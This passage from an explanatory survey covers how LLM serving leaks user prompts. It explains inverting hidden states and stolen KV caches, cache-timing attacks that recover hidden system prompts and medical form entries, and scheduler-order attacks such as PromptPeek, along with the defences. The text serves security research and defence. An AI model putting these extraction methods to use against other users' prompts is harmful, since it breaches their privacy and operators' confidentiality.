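Dong and Qu and their colleagues recovered most of a prompt, but their results leave open whether the missing tokens were still present in the hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that they were. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Their theorem says that, with probability one,

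s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. It covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, if their components are smooth in a precise sense. The developers must also have drawn the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and trained the model for a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

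The proof starts from the squared distance between the final states of any two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes it exactly. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues find weights for which the two states differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights have no chance of landing in a set without volume, and training almost never moves them into one. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for every pair at once.

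The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round, so two states that differ in theory could become identical in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two that matched. In Llama 3.1, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match. They also found no matches when they stored the weights at lower precision.

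The theorem implies that the last token's state identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state alone to future work. The method they demonstrate needs the model's weights and the state at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, which also makes prefix caching possible. Once the beginning of a prompt is known, only one next token fits the next state.

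Testing the positions in order reduces the search for a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, from about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts to at most a million comparisons. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts perfectly from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in an average of 28 seconds each. They also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from two larger models with low-precision weights.

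The theorem applies to a model's hidden states, not to its answers, since thousands of different questions have the answer "yes". An ordinary customer of a chat service never receives hidden states, and the theorem doesn't help anyone obtain them. The practical risk depends on who can obtain them, for example through split inference, an interface that returns internal data or a leaked cache.

### The KV cache

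Servers discard most hidden states after using them but keep the KV cache, sometimes for hours, and may copy it between machines. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a conversation can be recovered from a stolen cache. The tests used 1,000 real conversations from a public data set and seven models with one to eight billion parameters.

Their most effective attack compares the stolen cache entries with those the attacker's own copy of the model produces for candidate tokens. The cache of a single layer is enough. They scored the recovered text by how similar its meaning was to the original, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores under 0.1. The scores below are for an attacker who had also studied the caches produced by known inputs.

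| Model that produced the cache | Attacker's copy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | The same model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | The original Llama (7B) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The attack requires the model's weights, or at least those of a closely related model. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a company some protection if an outsider steals a cache. The requirement doesn't protect customers from the provider, because the weights of open models are public and the provider of a closed model has that model's weights.

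Luo and colleagues also loaded stolen caches into a model and had it repeat the text they encoded. This attack was less exact, with an average similarity of 0.58, and required the cache from every layer. They still expect it to work when a server discards parts of the cache to save memory, because the remaining parts often preserve the gist.

### Recurrent state

Some recent models avoid the growing memory demands of a KV cache by using a recurrent state in many of their layers. This is a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each new token. Each entry mixes information from many tokens, so an operator can't delete one sentence by deleting its entries, as they could in a KV cache.

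Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested what an observer could infer from a small part of such a state. They wrote histories for invented people, each containing one of four private conditions and one of four secret words. From 0.17% of a Qwen model's recurrent state, at reduced precision, they identified the condition 84% and 89% of the time in two runs, and the secret word 43% and 34% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

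Some of the information remained after the conversation moved on. After 24 further turns about public matters, Fu and colleagues still identified the condition 42% of the time, compared with 21% in matched conversations that had never contained it. In another test, they estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from the state left by those authors' comments. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age.

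These results are much weaker than those for the KV cache. The observer chose among a few known possibilities or estimated an attribute, and never rebuilt a prompt. But the observer saw only a tiny part of the state, so the experiments don't show how much someone could recover from all of it.

### Adding noise, shuffling and encrypting

Adding random noise to stored numbers is the simplest defence, and it worked best for embeddings. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that cut their main measure of recovery to 13% of its original value while making search results only about 2% worse. They tested it only against an attacker who did not account for the noise.

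A model that has to continue calculating from noisy numbers is less tolerant of the noise. Luo and colleagues added enough noise to the KV cache to cut Llama 3.1's score on a general-knowledge test from 67% to 28%, but their strongest attack still recovered nearly everything from some models. More noise made the models useless. Qu and colleagues recovered 79.5% of tokens from noisy hidden states, and Dong and colleagues could not stop their own translation attack without badly damaging the model's output.

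Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, instead train the shared representation to carry as little information about the prompt as the task allows. They report that this reduces attackers' success by up to 35%. An attack like Qu and colleagues' would still recover more than half of the tokens after a reduction of that size.

Other schemes split each number into random-looking shares and give them to different parties. For instance, two parties could represent 7 by holding 12 and −5. The parties can do additions and many multiplications on their shares without learning the number, but other steps are slow when done on shares. To save time, some schemes let one party see the real values in a shuffled order during those steps. *PermLLM* (2024) calculates that there are more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders, but says that its security isn't provable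 in the information-theoretic sense. *CENTAUR* (2024), which describes a similar scheme, based its case for security partly on nobody having yet broken such a scheme.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues did so the following year in *Hidden No More* (2025). As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, their method also works through a prompt in sequence, using a language model to rank the most likely next tokens. The number of possible orders is a poor measure of security, because shuffling a list leaves its contents unchanged. *PermLLM* acknowledges this weakness, but only for an attacker with enough computing power to try every possible prompt. It also shows the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, rather than to the model's provider. Luo and colleagues similarly criticise KV-Shield, an earlier scheme that shuffles the KV cache, for using the same order every time and preserving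 the overall distribution of the values.

Ordinary encryption doesn't have this weakness, but it can be slow for such large amounts of data. In Luo and colleagues' test, encrypting and decrypting one gigabyte of cache took about 3.0 seconds, while computing it from scratch took 3.4 seconds, so keeping an encrypted cache would save a server almost no time. The test was a deliberate worst case with unoptimised software, and a well-engineered system should be faster.

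The paper's own defense, KV-Cloak, took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte. It multiplies each block of the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the block's tokens into a new random order each time. The server can reverse these changes exactly, so the model's test scores stayed the same. Every attack in the paper then recovered text no closer to the prompt than random text.

KV-Cloak still isn't equivalent to encryption. By Luo and colleagues' formula, finding the secret matrices for blocks of 16 tokens would take about 10¹⁹ steps, whereas the shortest-key version of AES, the standard cipher, has about 10³⁸ possible keys. Larger blocks would take far more steps. The scheme is also new, and the history of shuffled hidden states is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack it before relying on it.

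### Trusted hardware

Encryption protects a cache while it is stored or sent to another machine, but the server has to decrypt it before use. Confidential computing, such as confidential virtual machines, is meant to protect the cache during use too, by isolating the running program from the operator. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, so customers can check it before sending a prompt. If the model and all its working data stay inside the protected area, the operator can't read the prompt, the answer, the hidden states or the KV cache.

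Large services have a strong reason not to keep everything in the protected area. According to Luo and colleagues, the KV cache is so big that fast designs deliberately move it to ordinary memory or storage. The operator can then copy the cache without breaking any protection and, if it has the model's weights, recover the prompts. Luo and colleagues intended KV-Cloak for this situation. It disguises the cache so that it can be stored outside the protected area. The keys can stay inside because they take up less than a megabyte for an 8-billion-parameter model.

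Even if trusted hardware seals the program perfectly, the operator can see when each encrypted request arrives, roughly how long it is, how long the machine works on it and how much data it returns. All the inferences from timing and length therefore remain possible. These include inferences by a provider that has prepared an early-exit model to leak, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Trusted hardware also doesn't separate customers from one another. If the protected program shares a prefix cache among them, a customer can still detect a cache hit from the shorter wait.

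Power consumption can also leak some information about earlier text. Fu and colleagues ran a mixture-of-experts model in one partition of an NVIDIA graphics processor while a program running under an ordinary user account read the power use of the whole chip. The model's stored history affected which experts it used for later, public text, and therefore how long the chip was busy. By repeatedly sending public text to stored sessions, the program estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

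That is a small gain from a laborious measurement, and the partition wasn't running in confidential mode. But after earlier researchers used such readings to identify which model a customer was running, NVIDIA recommended switching them off in both partitioned and confidential systems.

### Protecting caches like prompts

Operators should protect stored or transferred KV caches as they protect the prompts that produced them. Only people allowed to read a customer's prompts should be able to read that customer's cache, and operators should encrypt the cache before sending it to any machine that isn't allowed to receive the text. Fu and colleagues recommend the same protection for recurrent state, and they also recommend clearing or recomputing it at the end of each session. They advise cloud operators to treat power readings from shared processors as customer data.

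Data-protection law may require the same. Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't extend to the states a model computes while answering, which can be turned back into the user's exact words. When a customer deletes a conversation, the operator therefore also has to find and delete the conversation's caches, embeddings and recurrent state, including copies on other machines.

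## How can a shared cache reveal what another user has sent?

Luo and colleagues needed a stolen copy of the KV cache to recover a prompt. Another tenant normally can't get one, but if tenants share a cache, the speed of an answer can reveal whether the cache contains a particular text. Researchers have used response times to check whether a cache held documents they already had and, with many more attempts, to recover unknown text. Recovery depended heavily on how much of the text they could predict.

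### Detecting a known text

A cache hit shortens the time to first token. If a prompt gets a hit and its sender has never submitted that text before, somebody else who shares the cache must have sent it recently.

The saving on each token is tiny. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process one token on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Loading the token's keys and values from the cache takes about 0.0002 milliseconds. But at that rate, caching a document of 12,000 tokens would save more than five seconds.

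Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could detect over the internet which documents another user had uploaded. They built an application that summarised uploaded files with a commercial model and, as is common, sent all its users' requests through one developer account. The attacker, an ordinary user of the application, had a list of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each. The victim uploaded some of these and some documents that were not on the list. The attacker detected the uploads with 89% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 5%. Such a detection could reveal, for instance, that a law firm's staff are studying a possible merger.

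Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap between cache hits and misses grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on a faster processor. On a busy server the gap almost disappeared, because the time requests spent waiting was far longer than the time the cache saved. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the gap was negligible even at one request per second.

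### Confirming a guess piece by piece

An observer who doesn't know the text must guess it, and prefix caching makes this easier. The cache matches tokens from the start of the prompt until the first difference, so a guess that is correct only at the start still gets a partial hit. The observer can keep the correct part and guess only what follows.

Suppose a cached prompt contains a six-digit booking code after some text the observer knows, and each digit is one token. Guessing the whole code at once could take a million attempts. If the server's timing confirms each digit separately, ten attempts per digit are enough, or 60 in total. In general, for a secret of n tokens with a possible values each, a server that matches k tokens at a time limits the number of attempts to

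(n / k) × aᵏ

Matching the code two digits at a time raises the limit from 60 to 300, and matching three at a time raises it to 2,000.

The open-source program SGLang matches prompts token by token, while vLLM matches them in 16-token blocks, according to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026). Operators can't simply abolish partial matches because, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out, they also let requests with different endings reuse the same preamble.

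Song and colleagues simulated the effect of larger blocks. When the server matched single tokens, their method recovered 91.5% of the tokens it tried to recover. With blocks of four tokens, it recovered 49%, and the average number of requests per token, including failures, rose from 215 to 471. But each hit on a larger block saves more time, which makes it easier for an attacker to detect.

Larger blocks also do little to protect a single missing detail when the observer knows the rest of the text. If the detail is one of five diseases, the observer needs at most five guesses, whatever the block size.

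### Hidden instructions and medical forms

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instructions of a chatbot on a local network. The chatbot ran on SGLang with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker could use the chatbot normally and could also send the model text that was not preceded by the hidden instructions.

With a single timing measurement, the researchers correctly identified 88% of cached tokens and mistook 10% of uncached tokens for cached ones. Repeated measurements improved these figures to 99% and 0.3%. Knowing which tokens to try was harder, so they trained a language model to guess them, using a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts after setting aside 200 of them as targets.

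They report recovering individual tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of 111 requests per recovered token. The share of whole prompts recovered can be much lower, because an attack that works through a text in order stops at the first token it can't guess. If each token had an independent 89% chance of being recovered, the attack would recover ten in a row 31% of the time and fifty in a row 0.3% of the time.

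In the experiment, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens per prompt, about one short sentence, from the 100 prompts where it did best. The most it recovered was the first 81 tokens of a travel planner's instructions, which took 10,260 requests. Song and colleagues blame the language model's predictions for most of the failures and expect the attack to recover more with a better predictor.

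Hidden instructions are also easier to target than private messages. The application sends them with every conversation, so the attacker could put them back in the cache at any time by using the chatbot. A private message that someone sends once may disappear from the cache before the attacker has made enough guesses.

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) instead tried to recover what patients had entered in a medical form. The application inserted the entries from six fields, including age, disease history and symptoms, into a fixed prompt. The attacker knew this prompt and had learned from about 16,000 structured consultations which entries tend to occur together. The service ran a 70-billion-parameter model on vLLM, and the attacker used it through a local connection.

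Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing guesses, first without practical limits and then with limited cache memory, a cap on the request rate and five minutes for the whole attack.

| Way of choosing guesses | Disease recovered, no limits | Disease recovered, with limits | Whole form recovered, no limits | Whole form recovered, with limits | Average attempts, no limits | Average attempts, with limits |
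|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from known entries | 60% | 45.5% | 22% | 8% | 6,868 | 1,350 |
| Simple statistical model of the fields | 59% | 54% | 26.5% | 12.5% | 2,904 | 1,086 |
| Word-by-word probabilities | 67.5% | 62% | 49% | 9.5% | 502,720 | 2,247 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 54% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 659,920 | – |

The limits had little effect on the best result for diseases, where the attacker chose from fairly common entries, and the disease alone may be the most sensitive entry for a patient. The limits had a much larger effect on whole forms. The word-by-word method recovered 49% of them with up to half a million attempts, but only 9.5% within five minutes.

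The form also helped the attacker by filling unused space in the disease and symptom fields with placeholder text, which made the position of later fields more predictable. Fields usually spanned more than one block, so the attacker could tell whether a whole field matched even after miscounting the matching blocks. For 800-token prompts, the attacker could use timing to count the matching blocks correctly 86% of the time and to judge correctly whether fields matched 97% of the time.

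### How much the observer has to know

A private fact is easier to recover from a filled-in form than from a free-form message. An observer who knows the form has to guess only the blanks. To recover the fact from a message, the observer must also guess the words before it, because the match ends at the first wrong token.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, avoided noisy timing measurements by reading cache hits directly from model providers' usage figures. They used relays, which are companies that forward many customers' requests to the providers, often under a shared account.

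Researchers testing one relay's live service recovered, without error, a sequence of eight words that they had sent from a second account. They already knew that each word was one of four, so there were only 65,536 possible sequences. The test took 258 requests, half of them for a control run in which the second account sent nothing.

The number of requests rises quickly with the number of candidates. Sun, Cai and colleagues calculate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words from a list of 2,048. They tried two live runs with eight candidates per position, but both ended early because the service unexpectedly found no cached text for one of the wrong candidates, which made the comparison unreliable.

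Recovery was also harder when the service reported token usage less precisely. In an offline test with 192 words, all could be identified when the service reported usage to the nearest token, about 48 when it rounded down to multiples of four, and 16 or 17 when it rounded to multiples of eight.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the beginnings of 76 real conversations offline. They recovered the text up to the ninth token 18.9% of the time without any help, and 64.5% of the time when they knew the first token. Up to the seventeenth token, the rates were 11.4% and 51.3%. But opening words are often conventional, so these results give little indication of whether the method could recover names or other details later in a message.

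Pennas and colleagues studied such details without attacking a server. They used software that classed some of the text as personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts in three collections of chats. When the researchers hid these details, a small language model filled them in correctly in 23% to 53% of cases. But the software can also flag public figures and the dates of famous events, which are easier to guess and less private than a patient's name.

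### The observer's own traces, eviction and noise

Checking a cache also changes it, because the server stores the observer's guess like any other request. A second check of the same wrong guess may therefore produce a hit. Song and colleagues dealt with this by sending unrelated requests until the server discarded the old entries. This worked on their own machines, but for ethical reasons they did not try it on commercial services. Without this method, they say, an observer mostly has to wait for entries to expire, which took about five minutes on some services.

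The victim's text can also disappear from the cache in the meantime. *Mirage* (2026) notes that servers choose what to discard by rules designed for performance, such as removing whatever has gone unused the longest. Heavy traffic can therefore cut an attack short, but an operator can't rely on it to protect a particular prompt, especially at night, when the server is quiet and timing differences are also clearest.

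*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) judged existing demonstrations of prompt extraction unlikely to be real-world privacy threats because the experiments ran locally with no network delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, cleared the cache explicitly, and took more than 200 measurements per token. Song and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the latest version of their paper. They no longer use a special command to clear the cache, and they need about half as many requests. But their extraction test still runs on a local network, with target prompts from the same collection as the training data.

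These objections apply much less to document detection, which needs only one check per document and worked over the internet. Noise also matters less when the observer has another signal, such as reported token counts or the order in which the server answers several requests. Wu and colleagues used this order in an attack called PromptPeek.

A cache hit doesn't identify who sent the text. Zheng and colleagues consider this a critical limitation of the attack, since a recovered disease is of little use without a name attached. Sun, Cai and colleagues point out that this anonymity weakens when few customers share a cache. If only two competing companies share one, a company that gets a hit on text it never sent knows the other sent it.

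### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity reaches a threshold τ,

similarity(E(new question), E(stored question)) ≥ τ

the user receives the stored answer and the model doesn't run at all. Here E stands for the embedding. The questions don't have to start with the same words, so "Recommend a comedy film" can receive the answer to "Which funny film should I watch?"

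Semantic cache hits are easy to detect because they take milliseconds, while a new answer can take seconds. Zheng and colleagues distinguished hits from misses every time. The speed of a hit shows only that someone asked something similar, not which words they used. But the person asking also receives the answer written for that earlier user, which may repeat details from the earlier question, so a semantic cache can leak text even to someone who doesn't measure response times.

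A cache that matches questions by embedding similarity can also return the wrong answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that a small addition to a question can change the correct answer while hardly changing the embedding. "Which trains go to Turin on Saturday?" may be closer to the same question about Sunday than to a rewording of itself. If so, any similarity threshold low enough to accept the rewording also accepts the question about Sunday.

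Raising the threshold reduces both errors and savings. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured both on a collection of search queries. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache answered 85.6% of queries and the error rate was 34.3%. At 0.99, it answered only 10.9% and the error rate was 1.37%. On a collection of chatbot questions, the error rate at 0.80 was lower, at 11.4%. In a test on pairs of similar questions, *TweakLLM* (2025) found that, at a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits did not properly answer the question.

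These errors also mislead an observer. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that a particular person had a particular medical condition. The attacker and the victim both used a chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The victim asked for an agenda for a meeting about the person's treatment, and the attacker knew the general form of the request but not its exact wording.

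The attacker detected 81.4% of the matching requests with one attempt and 95.4% with five differently worded attempts. The false-positive rate with five attempts averaged 5.6%, but this average includes many requests on unrelated subjects, which almost never caused a false alarm. The rate was 15.2% when the victim had asked about the same person with a different condition.

Suppose an observer knows that Alice asked about one of ten equally likely conditions, and tests whether she asked about heart disease. With these error rates, a hit would raise the probability that she did from 10% to about 41%, so she would still be more likely to have asked about another condition.

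Zheng and colleagues tried to match legal questions without knowing their form in advance. They trained their software on 200,000 questions from 13 areas of law, then tested it on other questions, including some written by ChatGPT. It found a question similar enough to produce a cache hit for 43% of the questions about infringement and all of those about traffic accidents. The test only required identifying what a user had asked about, which is much easier than reconstructing the question.

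### Passages in the middle of a prompt

Prefix caching works poorly for applications that look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These applications typically put a user's profile or earlier conversation first and the retrieved passages after it. Two users' prompts may contain the same passage but begin differently, so the server has to process the passage again for the second user.

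Reusing only the matching prefix can leave a lot of repeated text to be processed again. *Tessera* (2026) studied two benchmarks in which applications insert stored notes into prompts. In more than 80% of requests, at least half of the inserted text had appeared before but lay beyond the matching prefix.

Some serving systems therefore reuse passages wherever they appear. They load most of a passage's stored keys and values and recompute the rest, because keys and values also depend on the text before the passage. The amount of recomputation can depend on that text, which gives an observer another quantity to measure.

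Sun, Liu and colleagues studied this leak in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026), using vLLM with LMCache, a program that reuses such passages. They first showed that ordinary prefix timing fails here unless the observer knows the private opening that comes before the document. When the observer knew both the opening and the document, a cache hit saved 17.68 milliseconds. With the wrong opening, the saving fell to 0.06 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from noise.

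Reusing passages restored the timing signal. In prompts of about 16,000 tokens, a cached document reduced the average time to first token from 8,120 to 7,656 milliseconds. The time also depended on how the text fitted into LMCache's blocks of 256 tokens, and Sun, Liu and colleagues used this to estimate the length of hidden text to within 30 tokens. But SpliceLeak, their method for recovering the words, starts from the exact length, which this estimate doesn't provide.

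The tests of SpliceLeak varied how much the observer already knew. In the easiest case, the observer knew a template with one blank and had a short list of possible entries, such as five diseases. SpliceLeak picked the right entry in all 30 tests on each of two models, with about 21 requests per test. But the observer knew all the text before the blank, and the paper says wrong guesses got slower responses because they broke the prefix match. So an ordinary prefix cache could leak the same information in much the same way.

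The harder tests used 50 sets of hidden instructions and 15 free-form questions. SpliceLeak recovered ten tokens from each, using 63 requests per token. However, the researchers gave it 21 candidates for each position and made sure the correct token was always among them. The tests therefore show that an attacker could use timing to pick the right token from a list, but not that an attacker could produce the list. Sun, Liu and colleagues expect free-form questions to require at least 100 candidates per token, and correspondingly more requests.

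The defence, SpliceDefense, pads the private text to fill whole blocks, which hides its length. It also makes the server always recompute the block where the private text meets the shared passage, even when the server could have skipped that work, which hides whether a guess is correct. The rest of the passage still comes from the cache, so the server keeps most of the benefit of caching.

In the free-form tests, correct guesses were 104 milliseconds faster than wrong ones without the defence and 9 milliseconds slower with it. The paper treats the 9-millisecond difference as practically zero, but a consistent difference in either direction could still help an observer. Measuring the observer's remaining advantage would give better evidence of how well the defence works.

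The reported overhead of padding is also too low. Padding added an average of 7.5 tokens and less than 5 milliseconds per request, but the researchers measured this with 16-token blocks. With the 256-token blocks used for the length measurements, padding would average about 128 tokens, which would take roughly 17 milliseconds at the processing speed they report.

SpliceDefense also doesn't hide whether a document is in the cache, because caching still saves most of the document's processing time. To hide this, a server must keep a separate cache for each tenant, as Sun, Liu and colleagues recommend, or conceal the time saved.

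## Can the order and timing of the queue reveal another user's prompt?

The time that a cache hit saves is hard to conceal because the hit also affects other requests in the queue. It can move a request ahead of others, and it can make the requests behind it start sooner. An observer can use these effects to tell whether a text is in the cache without timing the request that contains it.

### Two ways to order a queue

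The simplest scheduling policy is first come, first served. It is the default in vLLM, although operators can assign priorities instead. This default policy treats users evenly but can use the cache inefficiently.

Suppose a cache has room for only one long prompt, and four requests arrive alternately from a travel company and a law firm. Each begins with its company's 4,000 tokens of instructions and ends with a 100-token question. If the server runs them in order of arrival, each request pushes the other company's instructions out of the cache, so the server processes all 16,400 tokens. If it runs both travel requests and then both legal ones, it processes each set of instructions only once, for a total of 8,400 tokens.

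*SGLang* (2023), which introduced the serving program of that name, proposes a policy called longest prefix match that groups requests in this way. It gives priority to the request whose opening shares the most tokens with the cache. The paper proves that, for a fixed group of requests, this policy reads the largest possible share of prompt tokens from the cache if the cache can hold the longest request. *Inference Auctions* (2026), which proposes letting users bid for a place in the queue, uses only orders of this kind so that bidding doesn't reduce reuse.

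The SGLang paper acknowledges that the policy can starve some requests. If travel questions kept arriving, the law firm's could wait indefinitely.

The policy also makes the order of service depend on what other people have sent. Suppose the cache holds a stranger's prompt that begins "Draft a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", and each word is one token. Another user has three requests waiting:

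| Order of arrival | Request | Tokens matching the cache | Order under longest prefix match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft a letter to my landlord about the rent | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Draft a letter to my landlord about the noise | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | Draft a letter to my landlord about the broken window | 9 | 1 |

Under first come, first served, the requests run in the order 1, 2, 3 regardless of what is in the cache. Under longest prefix match, the third request runs first. If the server handles requests one at a time, the user sees the third request answered first, which suggests that somebody's prompt continued with the word "broken".

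A difference of one token is enough to change the order, because the scheduler counts matching tokens exactly. Reusing one token saves less than half a millisecond, but one extra matching token can shorten a request's wait by the full duration of every request it overtakes.

### PromptPeek

Wu and colleagues used this effect in PromptPeek to recover prompts one token at a time. The attacker, an ordinary user, had a language model suggest likely next tokens and learned from the order of the answers which suggestion was right. The target server ran the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single A100 processor using SGLang, which at the time used longest prefix match by default.

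The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge. In the hardest case, the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. In the second, the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's entries, such as an age or an income. In the third, the attacker knew the entries and the model's answer and wanted the template, which the company that wrote it may treat as a trade secret.

The tests used 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, 153 prompts that assign the model a role, and 1,000 short instructions. The last three columns show the share of each set that the attacker recovered completely.

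| What the attacker knew | Success rate, including partial recovery | Average share of text recovered | Fill-in-the-blank prompts | Role prompts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 81% | 31% | 78% | 90% |
| The template | 99% | 99% | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |
| The entries and the answer | 98% | 91% | 57% | 98% | 99.5% |

The success rates include prompts that the attacker recovered only in part, which makes the results look more uniform than they were. Without prior knowledge, the attacker recovered fewer than a third of the marketplace prompts in full. Wu and colleagues attribute this to those prompts' unusual structure, emojis and typing errors, which made the next token hard to predict. The other two sets came from public collections with more regular wording.

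Prior knowledge also reduced the number of guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, recovering the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with some. For a prompt asking for a diet and exercise plan, an attacker who knew the template recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests. These figures count only the guesses, not the other requests the attack needed to make the order visible.

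One unpredictable word could stop the recovery. When a prompt asked for a translation of a Turkish sentence, 1,200 requests were not enough to find the sentence's first token.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. In the tests that produced these success rates, only one other user was sending prompts, and the attacker made predictions with the same model that the server was running. The experiment also ran on local machines. On a public cloud, a guess might reach a machine that doesn't hold the target prompt, a problem Wu and colleagues left to future work.

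A separate test, using general chat prompts, measured how other traffic affected the attack. The average length of the recovered text stayed about the same up to around 200 simulated users, who together sent a little under one request per second. With more users, it fell sharply because new requests filled the memory and the server discarded the target prompt before the attacker had finished. With 200 users, reducing the processor's usable memory from 80 gigabytes to less than 70 had a similar effect.

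Techniques that save memory can therefore help an attacker by keeping prompts in the cache longer. Wu and colleagues repeated the role-prompt test with a version of Llama 3 that stores less data per token, and recovered all 153 prompts in full at every level of knowledge. They expect the same problem when servers move old cache entries to ordinary memory or disk instead of deleting them.

They reported the attack to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. When the paper appeared in February 2025, only ByteDance, where three of the seven authors worked, had acknowledged the side channel, and discussions with SGLang's developers about a remedy were continuing. SGLang's documentation now lists first come, first served as the default and longest prefix match as an option. For *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao checked ten widely used serving programs in October 2026 and found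 that all ten ran waiting requests in order of arrival by default.

### How one hit speeds up the whole queue

Wu and colleagues did not study first-come, first-served scheduling because they considered it unsuited to cache sharing. But servers do combine the two. The order of service then doesn't depend on the cache, though a cache hit still shortens the wait for every request behind it.

If a server runs requests one at a time, and the request in position i takes wᵢ seconds, the request in position j finishes after

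Fⱼ = w₁ + w₂ + … + wⱼ

A hit that shortens the first request by s seconds makes every Fⱼ smaller by s. Suppose a travel question takes 0.41 seconds without the cache or 0.01 seconds with it, and three unrelated requests of 0.10 seconds each follow it. Those three finish after 0.51, 0.61 and 0.71 seconds without the cache, and after 0.11, 0.21 and 0.31 seconds with it. The server does only 0.40 seconds less work, but each of the four requests finishes 0.40 seconds earlier.

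Sun and Xiao found the same pattern on a server that processes several requests in each step, as real servers do. They used vLLM to run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an otherwise idle L40S, a data-centre graphics processor. When one request reused 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Answers already being generated also sped up. Their next six tokens arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds earlier when another request reused 256 to 4,096 cached tokens.

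Even a cache hit that saves only a few tokens can be detectable, because each step has a token limit and those few tokens can determine whether a later request fits into one step or has to wait for the next. In one test, a hit on only 16 tokens made most of the requests behind it finish about 0.16 seconds earlier. The response time of the request with the hit was almost useless for detecting it, with an advantage of 0.07, but the response times of the later requests gave an advantage of 0.987.

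An observer can use this to test whether a text is in the cache. The observer still has to send a request containing the text, but can read the result from other, unrelated requests. A server therefore can't hide a cache hit just by delaying its answer to the request that contains the text.

Sun and Xiao tested this while replaying recorded conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud as the other users' requests. With the load at up to half of the server's capacity, the observer detected cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter and at half of capacity, the response time of the request containing it gave an advantage of at most 0.19, because varying queue waits obscured the time saved by caching.

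False alarms were rare. In an analysis done after the experiment, the observer answered "cached" in 732 of the 733 trials where the text was cached and in one of the 782 where it was not. The sample was too small to rule out a somewhat higher false-alarm rate, which would matter if few of the tested texts were in the cache.

A more realistic experiment used an application that retrieved passages from 48 Wikipedia articles to answer a user's questions. The observer had to identify which of four passages the application had retrieved first, which would reveal roughly what the user had asked about. The observer was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. But the observer knew when the user was asking, which an outsider usually would not know.

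### Where the signal weakens

Results were less consistent with several servers, a larger model or a faster processor. The table gives the advantage from a single test of one text. In all but the last two rows, each copy of the 8-billion-parameter model ran on its own L40S processor.

| Setting | Length of the text in tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
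| One copy | 1,024 | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |
| Two copies, with matching prompts sent to the same copy | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four copies, with matching prompts sent to the same copy | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two copies, with requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
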